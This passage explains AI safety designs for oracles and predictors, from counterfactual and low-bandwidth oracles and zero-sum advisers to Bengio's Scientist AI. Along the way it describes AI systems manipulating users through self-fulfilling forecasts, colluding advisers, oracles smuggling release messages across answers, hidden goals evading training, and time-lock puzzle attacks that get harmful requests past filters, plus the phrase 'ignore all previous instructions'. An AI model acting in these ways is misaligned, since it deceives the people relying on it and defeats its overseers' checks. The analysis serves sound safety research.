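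During training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. It received feedback only on those forecasts, and the company always earned 6 when the forecast was hidden, so each round of feedback moved the forecast towards 6. The error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, and more training could not have removed it. If a company earns c when its forecast is hidden, the network learns to forecast c, but the company earns 1.3 × c when that forecast is published, so the forecast is off by 0.3 × c. If developers ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error is about 19. This error measures how much the announcements change profits, and even a perfect forecaster of profits without announcements would have the same error.

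The experiment confirms the algebra but is a weak test of safety, because the researchers specified the public's reaction themselves and the network was too simple to plan to manipulate anyone.

The method also works when the answer is more than one number. Developers can request several forecasts at once, hide them together and add up the scores. They can also ask the oracle to name the most likely of several outcomes and state its probability, o. One suitable score is 2oF − o², where F is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it does not. An honest report then earns o² on average, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome. For example, naming an outcome with a 60% chance earns an average of 0.36, while naming one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

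### What hiding an answer requires

The design suits forecasts better than inventions, because someone, or an automated system, has to check the hidden answer without letting it affect the outcome. An automated system can count deaths or look up a profit. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will give useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. A request for a cure for pancreatic cancer is harder still. To check a hidden molecule, a laboratory would have to make it and doctors would have to give it to patients, so people would be acting on an answer that nobody is supposed to read.

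Hiding answers can also do harm. In the heat example, 250 people whom the city could have saved die each time a forecast is hidden. Officials who received a blank page in July would be strongly tempted to ask another oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against doing that, and the fictional companies show why. Suppose that whenever the first oracle's forecast is hidden, investors ask a second oracle, which announces 6. The company earns 7.8, and the automated system scores the first oracle against that figure, so the first oracle learns to announce 7.8. If investors likewise turn to the first oracle whenever the second's forecast is hidden, the second is scored against earnings of 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The two forecasts push each other up until both are close to 10.5, the self-consistent figure. The design fails even though neither oracle has been rewarded for an answer that people read.

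Two companies selling competing oracles could cause this without meaning to, if each ran its own random device. They could prevent it by agreeing to hide their answers to the same question at the same time, but every other source of similar forecasts would have to join the agreement.

When people rely on an oracle, its silence also changes their world greatly. A week without a forecast is ordinary in the first summer, but after twenty summers the city may have dismissed its own forecasters, and a blank page may cause panic or leave officials waiting for instructions. The hidden weeks then show what happens when a city suddenly loses its oracle, which is not what officials want to know. Heitzig raises a more basic objection. Once people have read an answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so if the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes the wrong world.

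An answer can still be harmful even if the oracle earns no reward for manipulation. If people ask it to predict the text of next year's most popular investment guide, and a swindler is going to write that guide, an accurate answer will reproduce the swindle. Short numerical answers leave less room for harmful content than long documents do.

### Hiding the answer only inside a model

Holtman's design lets people see every answer. The oracle builds a model of the world from its observations and uses it to construct an imaginary world for planning, in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens there and displays it on a real screen. The city would get a forecast every Monday, and each one would still be a prediction of how many people would die without it.

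The oracle has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen, which is difficult if they have never seen one. The 2017 design provides evidence by hiding answers at random, which Holtman regards as a kind of exploration. He suggests that a more sophisticated system could learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, in a week when the city asked only about bus delays, officials learned nothing about deaths from heat, much as if the screen had been blank.

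Without such evidence, a mistake could go unnoticed. Suppose an error in the model leads the oracle to forecast that the company in the experiment would earn 9 if nobody saw a forecast, when the correct figure is 6. The oracle announces 9, and the company earns 4.2 + 5.4 = 9.6, so the forecast appears to be off by only 0.6. The correct forecast would have appeared to be off by 1.8, so anyone judging the two by the published record would prefer the wrong one.

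A second oracle causes the same problem for Holtman's version. If people in the imaginary world consult another oracle when their screen is blank, the answer no longer describes a world without forecasts. The design also requires designers to specify the imaginary world and make the oracle plan only within it. Holtman specifies such a system mathematically, but the specification doesn't show how reliably training would produce one.

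### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, it can say only "yes" or "no", and neither word seems likely to persuade anyone to release it. For broader questions, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

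People read every answer, so this oracle can earn reward through its effects. The design limits the effects it can have. Suppose the list contains 26 companies, and the question is which company's shares will rise most over the next week. The oracle names one, people act on the answer, and after a week the developers compute:

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank of the chosen company's shares. First place earns 1, sixth place earns 0.8, and last place earns 0.

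The reward must again be episodic. An oracle that cared about its total score could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Twenty answers of "yes" or "no" can spell out any of about a million messages, and nobody will have checked that all of them are safe. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers it plausible that many ways of training an oracle would make it indifferent to later answers by default, but its authors don't know how to make that more likely.

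Several oracles could also split a message between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but the designers would not have checked the 1,024 combinations. If they cannot score either half until they have both, each oracle could supply part of a message that gets them released. The designers can prevent this by verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, but only if the question divides into parts they can check separately.

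A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best answer when it speaks. Suppose the oracle must name which of three companies' shares will rise most. They would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if it said nothing, and being named adds half a percentage point. If the oracle names the second company, its shares rise by 4.5%, so the first company is still the only right answer. If being named adds two points instead, naming the second company makes its shares rise by 6%, more than the first company's 5%. The oracle can then earn full reward by naming either company, and its choice decides which one's shares rise most.

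To tell whether a question passes this test, developers need some idea of how people will react to each answer. Reactions are easier to predict for a question about three companies than for one about war or a banking crisis, where a single "yes" could change the outcome.

The low-bandwidth oracle can learn from subjective judgements, which the counterfactual oracle cannot do unless somebody reads the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. An oracle that can only name a project has little room to flatter the funder, but it could still learn to pick projects that funders overrate.

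The restriction also limits what people can learn. An oracle that answers in ten bits can pick one molecule from 1,024 that chemists have already listed, but it cannot describe one they have never considered.

### Advisers that compete on accuracy

Another approach is to let people read every answer and ask the oracle what would follow from each action they might take. If a forecast assumes a particular action, it cannot change the outcome by influencing which action people take. But people then choose one action, and only the forecast for that action gets checked.

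Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, which falls to 20% with extra care. The hospital gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. No forecast can be accurate, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care and a risk of 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to ordinary care and a risk of 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to deny the patient extra care.

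The hospital could instead ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, then choose the option with the lower risk. With the scoring rule from the mole example, an honest adviser scores 0.84 on average, because the hospital gives extra care and 20% of patients die. But an adviser that falsely claims the risk with extra care is 95% scores 0.91 on average, because the hospital gives ordinary care and 90% of patients die, as forecast. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient gets the extra care. The dishonest adviser scores higher because a death rate of 90% is closer to certainty than one of 20%.

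This is a general problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can keep a single adviser honest if people always take the action they prefer. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to tell the adviser which outcomes are good. Choosing every action some of the time can encourage honesty, but the hospital would then have to deny extra care at random to patients who need it.

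Hudson's solution is to ask two advisers and reward each with its own score minus the other's. With more than two, each adviser's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards always add up to zero. If a predictable outcome raises both advisers' scores equally, the gain cancels out, so neither benefits from steering the hospital towards it.

Suppose both advisers correctly report that the risk without extra care is 90%, and the hospital believes the more favourable report about each option. The table shows what happens when they report different figures for the risk with extra care.

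| Adviser A's figure | Adviser B's figure | Does the hospital give extra care? | A's net score | B's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Yes | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 20% | 95% | Yes | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No | 0 | 0 |

If only one adviser lies, the hospital gives extra care anyway and the liar loses. If both lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. The only stable result in the table is therefore that both are honest. An equilibrium is a situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, people take the action they would have taken if they had known the truth. The reports on that action are honest, and the advisers have no incentive to lie about the other actions.

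He also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce honest advice about actions by accident.

The options must also be specific. An adviser asked about "extra care" could still influence which kind of extra care the doctors gave. Listing every treatment plan separately would leave less room for influence, but the list could be very long. Hudson shows that people can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to keep. With 1,024 plans, this takes ten comparisons.

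He tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions based on the forecasts. He deliberately set up the training so that the models could benefit from how their forecasts affected the user's choices.

With ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about whichever action the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit stopped rising. The effect reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by steering the user away from that action, and the less it learned about the action. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's benefit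 both kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum scoring reduced their steering. It worked faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering, provided that the two competing forecasts differed slightly. He produced both forecasts from one model by randomly switching off different parts of it. The results held when he changed the scoring rule and the user's way of choosing, but he had not tried the method on real data or in a more complex environment.

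Collusion could defeat this method. In the last row of the table, both advisers lie and the patients die, yet the advisers score as well as two honest ones. Neither gains from the agreement, and either could score higher by breaking it alone. But if the advisers had some other reason to want the hospital to withhold care, cooperating would not lower their scores. Copies of the same model might cooperate especially easily, because each could expect the other to reason as it does, and neither would gain if both broke the agreement.

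Hudson's proof also assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. If one adviser is much better than the other at forecasting a particular treatment, it scores above zero whenever the hospital chooses that treatment, so it again has a reason to steer the hospital toward it. Using copies of one model as advisers keeps their knowledge similar but makes collusion more likely.

### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

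In the example of the new company, an oracle could choose between three self-consistent answers: 10%, 80% and 90%. Heitzig would remove that choice with a rule that is easiest to follow in its interval form. Let g(p) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the single number p, and let a be the chance of success if it says nothing. The oracle calculates g(a), then g of that result, and so on, without publishing any of these numbers. The results approach a fixed point, p*, and the oracle reports the interval from a to p*.

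With Heitzig's formula for g and a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, the calculation gives 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14%, and so on towards 10%. The oracle announces "between 10% and 40%". If investors treat this as its midpoint, 25%, the company has about an 18% chance of success, which is inside the interval. If they settled on any other number in the interval, the chance would still be inside it, between 10% and 31%.

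Heitzig proves that this procedure gives the smallest self-consistent interval under two conditions. First, announcing a higher number must never reduce the chance of success, and g must have no jumps. Second, announcing a range must lead only to results that announcing a single number in that range could also produce. People often break the second condition, because uncertainty itself may unsettle them.

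In Heitzig's own version of the example, the founder reacts badly to ambiguity, which breaks that condition. He therefore uses a more general rule that also works for sets with gaps. The oracle reports the smallest set C for which:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C′. The equation means that if people narrow the answer down in any way and act on the narrower version, the result will still be in the set. It also means that every value in the set could result from some such narrowing. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest solution exists. For the ambiguity-averse founder, this solution covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and would be hard to explain to anyone.

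In both versions, the answer leaves out 80% and 90%, because a company that starts at 40% drifts down to 10%. Heitzig offers an alternative rule that includes every self-consistent number. The answer would then be 10% to 90%, which is more even-handed but much less informative for the founder.

The interval can also change abruptly. If the chance without an answer is 79%, the results drift down and the oracle reports 10% to 79%. If it is 81%, they drift up and the oracle reports 81% to 90%. A small error in estimating the baseline could therefore completely change a company's prospects. An oracle with a hidden goal could no longer choose the answer openly, but it could still achieve that goal by biasing the estimate.

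To check the baseline, developers would need cases in which the oracle said nothing, and random hiding provides them. Heitzig leaves open how an oracle should estimate reactions to answers it never gives. His proposal so far consists of proofs and calculated examples, with no trained system.

The rule also doesn't protect the founder from the answer. Her company had a 40% chance of success before she asked and about 18% afterwards. Heitzig accepts such effects. In his design, the part of the system that learns to predict reactions is scored only on accuracy, and a separate search works out which set to report. Scientist AI divides the work similarly and also restricts how deployed answers can affect training.

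### The designs compared

| Design | What it removes | What it assumes | Can it still learn from users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Reward for the effects of answers that people read | A scorer can check hidden answers, the oracle cares only about the current question, and nobody gets a similar answer elsewhere | Yes, from what happens when answers are hidden, but not from ratings of answers people have read |
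| Holtman's planning oracle | Any benefit, in the planning model, from people reading the answer | The model correctly predicts how people behave when they see a blank screen | Yes, from records of how people behave, especially after uninformative answers |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Most ways of putting a harmful message into an answer | The whole list is safe, the reward is episodic, and naming an answer does not change which one is best | Yes, from outcomes and from users' judgements |
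| Zero-sum advisers | Reward for steering people towards predictable actions | The advisers know the same things and do not collude, and the options are specific | Yes, from the results of the actions people choose |
| Heitzig's set of probabilities | The choice between self-consistent answers | The oracle correctly predicts reactions to answers it has not given, including to silence | Yes, from outcomes, provided that training never rewards the selection of a particular set |

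## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without feedback from its own answers

A counterfactual oracle cannot raise its score by influencing people, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have developed since 2025, uses a different method to remove the incentive to influence people. People can read every answer the system releases, but its developers are not allowed to use anything that happens afterwards to train or select the model that gave the answer.

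### From proposal to laboratory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with a dozen colleagues, proposed AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. Its uses would include scientific research, monitoring AI agents, and helping people build superintelligent systems more safely. To keep the system from becoming an agent, the paper suggested fixing the training objective independently of real-world interactions, or asking it only counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, developed the first suggestion into a mathematical framework.

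Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and had not decided what its product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail, a tool that could be attached to other companies' models to block harmful behaviour. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

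None of these reports describes a finished system, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. Early products may also differ from the paper's design. Bengio and colleagues specify that the central model should not start as an ordinary language model, although they would count experiments with one as useful evidence. But at LawZero's launch, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that open-source models would train the system.

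### Separating claims from facts

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that a city's filling stations will run out of petrol next week. An ordinary language model learns to write similar columns, and may pick up patterns that reflect the columnist's aims. Scientist AI's developers would instead record that the columnist made this claim, along with the newspaper and date. That record is true even if the columnist is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and they call converting raw text into these records contextualization.

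Something can be recorded as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A depot's log of tanker deliveries would probably qualify. A remark such as "Red is the best color" is recorded as the fact that a particular person said it. Moral claims are recorded the same way, so the designers don't have to decide whether they can be true.

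Separating facts from claims takes judgement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims for the system to weigh. They describe what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method. A mistake could be serious, because when the developers record a statement as fact, the system treats it as certain.

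The columnist's claim still matters as evidence. Whenever the training data includes a record of somebody claiming X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. It therefore learns to estimate whether claims are true as well as who makes them. People can ask it "Will the petrol run out?" or "Would an expert say that the petrol will run out?", and the answers may differ.

### Estimating a probability

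The central model, called the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probability the system gives each possible causal model of the world before seeing any records. It is higher for models with shorter descriptions. Pₙ is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted towards the models that explain the records better.

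Suppose petrol runs out in 5% of weeks, and the columnist predicts a shortage before 60% of real shortages and in 20% of ordinary weeks. Once the column appears, the probability of a shortage is:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 13.6%

The depot's log shows late tankers before 80% of shortages and in 10% of ordinary weeks. If it then shows them this time, the probability rises to 56%, assuming the column and the delays are otherwise unrelated. In this design, an honest answer is one that follows from the prior and the records, regardless of its effect on the reader. It can still be wrong if the records are poor or the computation is inadequate.

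The Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations written by a second model, the Explainer. Suppose the question is how likely a shortage is, and the Explainer generates a strike at the port as a possible cause. If the Predictor gives the strike a 20% chance, and a shortage a 70% chance with the strike and a 5% chance without it, the average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%. A direct answer of 30% would contradict that average, and training penalises such contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that current frontier models receive no such training, and that a predictor without this consistency gives answers that depend on how someone breaks up the question.

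### Deciding whether to release an answer

A scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, controls how each estimate is used. Before releasing an answer, it runs a check called the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event H is if people see the answer and how likely H is if they do not. The designers choose H and describe it in ordinary language.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The scaffold therefore returns "noprediction" instead of the figure.

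The formal rule compares log-odds, where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, α. In the toxin example, the increase would be about 3.0 if the chance of harm without the answer were 2%. A threshold of 0.1 would let each answer raise the odds of harm by up to about 10%. Because the rule compares ratios, a rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts almost as much as a rise from 2% to 17%.

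The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safer than giving one. But people could die if the city that relied on weekly forecasts of deaths from heat did not receive one. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of a model's released answers never help to adjust or select that model. For the current training run, this rules out:

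- rewarding answers for users' ratings, return visits or anything else that happens after release;
- adding the outcomes of the Predictor's own answers to the dataset while that run continues;
- choosing between saved versions of the model by their errors or popularity after release;
- rewarding effects that developers merely predict or want, such as the approval of simulated users.

Developers may choose between saved versions by how well they fit the fixed dataset. They may also train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of its own answers. The training signal penalises a forecast for differing from Pₙ, which does not depend on what people later do with the released answer. The scaffold may search databases or run programs, as long as the results only help answer the current question and do not train the Predictor to steer the world. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question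 to the next, so a plan that needed one would fail.

An informal ban could miss an indirect reward, so Bengio and colleagues add a formal condition. They consider relabellings of future events that leave the past unchanged and keep the prior probability of every possible future the same. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers after such a relabelling.

In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right is self-fulfilling. A Predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the marker to position 10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Left and right are interchangeable here, so the condition requires the forecast for a step right from position 5 to equal the forecast for a step left from position −5. This Predictor gives 75% for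 the first and 25% for the second, so the condition excludes it. The condition still allows a Predictor that steers the marker to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place.

The strength of the formal condition therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which nobody has analysed. The researchers call the condition strong and hard to test from a model's behaviour, and they have not established exactly how it relates to the informal ban. The condition also applies to training, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry with lopsided mistakes.

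### The safety bound

Training starts from random parameters and involves chance throughout, so it could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem is:

P(the Predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

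To define the two factors, the researchers sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from Pₙ. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when Predictors are chosen at random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

Suppose that before training, at most one in a trillion Predictors in any band is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. After training, at most 1,000 × 10⁻¹², or one in a billion, is dangerous in any band. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most one in a billion. But if training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound would be 1 and would not rule anything out.

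The researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor in practice, so their case depends on arguments that both are small. They restrict the argument to harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to approve bad replies at 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

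That figure depends entirely on assuming independence, which the researchers do only for illustration. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single fault, such as misreading indirect references to self-harm, that makes it approve all 10,000 replies. R_shell is then at least one in a million, no matter how many moments the harm requires.

An appendix makes this argument more carefully, using geometry. Suppose a Predictor answers 10,000 questions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm. If its errors are equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 questions account for 1% of its total squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 5% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹. But real errors may not be spread so evenly. Some kinds of error barely affect the training loss, so many Predictors in a band may make them. If the harmful errors are among these, dangerous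 Predictors could be common. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to safety questions, so that errors on them raise the training loss more.

Consequence-invariance is their reason for expecting C_bad to be small. If the training signal never rewards harmful effects, training can favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something it does reward, such as fitting the data. Researchers could test this by training many Predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, R_shell would have to be larger than claimed, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

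| Statement | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad limits how much training multiplies the dangerous share | Proved |
| The exact posterior, Pₙ, is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| An objective that rewards preferred futures breaks the formal symmetry | Argued informally |
| R_shell is tiny for the harms that matter | Argued, but not established for any specific case |
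| Training does not greatly multiply the dangerous share | Assumed, with arguments for it |
| A guardrail using exact Pₙ would keep the total risk below A_safe | Assumed |
| The prior and the dataset do not favour a harmful outcome | Assumed |

The assumption about total risk matters because α limits each answer separately. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, every answer would stay below a threshold of 0.1. If the increases added up, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000.

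The definition of danger also uses Pₙ, the best estimate from the available records, instead of the true probability of harm. A Predictor could therefore count as safe and still cause a harm that the records give no sign of. LawZero's (2026) press release says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper does argue that training towards Pₙ serves both, but the deployed system still gives up some useful answers when the guardrail withholds them.

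### Hidden goals and self-fulfilling answers

An inner optimiser could behave well in training and pursue its own goal after release. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to either reveal its aims in the Explainer's statements or make coordinated errors on safety questions. Those errors would raise its loss, and the bound counts any dangerous Predictor. The reply is reasonable as far as the theorem goes, since the proof doesn't depend on what makes a Predictor dangerous. But a hidden goal is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. If it produced errors only in situations that training seldom covered, they would raise the loss only slightly, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is weakest for the failure that worries critics most.

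Self-fulfilling forecasts cause less trouble in training than they do for an oracle scored on outcomes. The Predictor treats a released answer as an action, and estimates what would follow from each possible release. The scaffold then looks for a fixed point, q:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

"Do" means that the system sets the released answer to q and works out the effects, without treating q as evidence about the past. For the bank threatened by a run, the scaffold could choose 10% over the other two fixed points because that answer makes a run least likely, whereas Heitzig would leave the choice to a mathematical rule. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can pick the answer that comes closest to being one.

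This is an improvement because it moves the choice out of the trained model and into code that people can inspect. But somebody still has to decide which outcomes are bad before the scaffold can choose between honest answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because the guardrail uses it, and the Predictor doesn't learn to pursue it as a goal.

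### Beliefs that the system does not put into words

Suppose a tank gauge at a petrol depot reads full because somebody has tampered with it. A model that predicts future readings might represent the tampering internally, because that improves its predictions. But if it learned to answer questions from inspectors' reports, it might still say that the tank is full, because an inspector would believe that. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021, means getting a model to report what it has inferred instead of what a person would think.

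Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by separating claims from facts. "The inspector reported a full tank" and "the tank is full" are different statements, and the Predictor must assign a probability to each. The Explainer must also generate possible causes in words, such as "somebody tampered with the gauge". The Predictor estimates how likely each cause is and uses these estimates to reach its final answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not support the answer makes the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

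The method applies only to information the system can express. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model could contain information that never appears in an explanation, and that they have not fully solved this problem. They argue that the safety bound does not need a full solution, because a Predictor that used hidden information to cause harm would still have to make the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare. This argument again depends on R_shell. It also covers only the specified harm, so the Predictor could omit the tampering from an ordinary answer without counting as dangerous.

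### Misuse

The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, so people could still deliberately use accurate answers to do harm, and isolated accidental errors could still cause harm. The Predictor doesn't filter its estimates, so an owner who removed the guardrail could read all of them. People could also connect the Predictor to other code to build an agent, which would need a separate safety argument.

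Outsiders would have fewer ways to manipulate the system. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system receives this as a record that somebody wrote those words, and LawZero expects it to have little influence on a model that has never learned to follow instructions. This defence seems plausible against simple tricks, but attackers might instead get the contextualization process to record a false claim as a measurement. The 2026 paper does not rule out attacks on that process or on the training data.

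### The limits of filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, challenge the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. They study filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs without access to its internal workings. Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a long time to open, because a computer has to carry out the steps one after another.

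Suppose an attacker locks a request for bomb-making instructions in a time-lock puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model computes for ten minutes, opens the puzzle and follows the request. A filter with one second per prompt cannot open the puzzle or even detect it. Ball and colleagues prove that if secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that attackers can exploit this way.

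They prove a similar result for outputs. For every language model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model it checks.

They apply these results to the 2025 proposal, in which one Scientist AI suggests experiments and a stronger one checks them for danger. The stronger one may miss some dangers, and it seems unnecessary if the first is as trustworthy as its designers claim. If a Scientist AI instead guards a more powerful agent, some prompts may get past it. They also ask why anybody would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is equally intelligent.

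The theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but the models in the proofs are artificial, so the theorems do not show that filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues point out, though, that weaknesses once dismissed as artificial have later led to real attacks. A Predictor that checks its own answers avoids the most direct version of the problem, since it isn't checking a model stronger than itself. A guardrail for commercial agents still faces the problem. According to TRT World, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. To defeat time-lock puzzles, it might also have to use about as much computation on each prompt as the agent does, which would be expensive.

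One answer to the question about untrusted agents is that an agent may be better at inventing plans and the Predictor better at judging them. But extra computation would not remove the limit on checking outputs. Suppose one plan in a hundred conceals harm and no efficient test can tell which. A well-calibrated guardrail would estimate a 1% chance of harm for each plan, so it would have to release all 100 or withhold 99 good ones to stop one bad one. Ball and colleagues add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, which a system that only predicts cannot do. The 2026 paper does not address their results.

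### From one training run to the next

Once a training run has ended and people have used the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues allow its developers to record the effects of its answers and add those records to a larger dataset for the next run. The records could include users' messages, their ratings and the outcomes of forecasts. The next Predictor could learn from a rating that a certain user liked a certain answer, but it would not be rewarded for producing answers that users like.

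This removes the incentive that made the teacher's oracle frighten her. The first Predictor is not rewarded for making the next dataset easier to predict, because its training has finished. The second is rewarded only for explaining records that already exist. Bengio and colleagues briefly make the same point, that the current training signal does not reward attempts to manipulate future data.

But influence can build up without being rewarded, as when retraining moved the bank forecasts towards a stable point. Suppose petrol runs out in 5% of weeks when there is no forecast, and in 5% + 0.75p of weeks when the system announces a probability p, because the forecast leads some drivers to fill their tanks early. Each run adds an equal number of new weeks to the old records. If the records leave out the forecasts, each new Predictor announces the average rate of shortages so far.

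| Training run | Forecast | Weeks with shortages after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 13.2% |

After ten runs, shortages are more than twice as common as they were before the forecasts began. Every run used a fixed dataset, and none rewarded a Predictor for its effects.

Scientist AI can avoid this mistake if the records include each forecast, because a later Predictor can then learn that forecasts cause shortages. It could work out that the only self-consistent forecast is 20%, which would make shortages four times as common as they would be with no forecast. The guardrail should withhold that forecast if the designers have listed petrol shortages as a harm. However, a guardrail that withholds forecasts mainly in risky weeks would bring back the missing-outcome problem and make the effect of forecasts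 hard to learn. Bengio and colleagues suggest running small tests in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. These tests would help, but people may react differently to a widely trusted oracle than they do in the tests.

The double counting that could keep the flood engineers relying on an old figure could also mislead a later Predictor. Ten columns by writers who had independently predicted a shortage would raise the probability of one above 99.9%, but ten that copied the first Predictor's forecast would add no evidence. Contextualization records who made each claim, but a columnist may not reveal that her claim came from the Predictor, or even know that it did.

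People could also reintroduce selection between training runs. The 2026 paper says in its introduction that the results of deployment must not shape the selection of future Predictors, but its detailed requirement covers only the objective, the updates and the choice of saved versions within the training process. Suppose LawZero trained two Predictors with different priors, released both, and based its next system on the one whose users were more satisfied. Each run could meet the detailed requirement, yet the comparison would reward influence on users. To follow the broader wording, developers would have to ignore such results when choosing a design, which would be hard for an organisation with customers.

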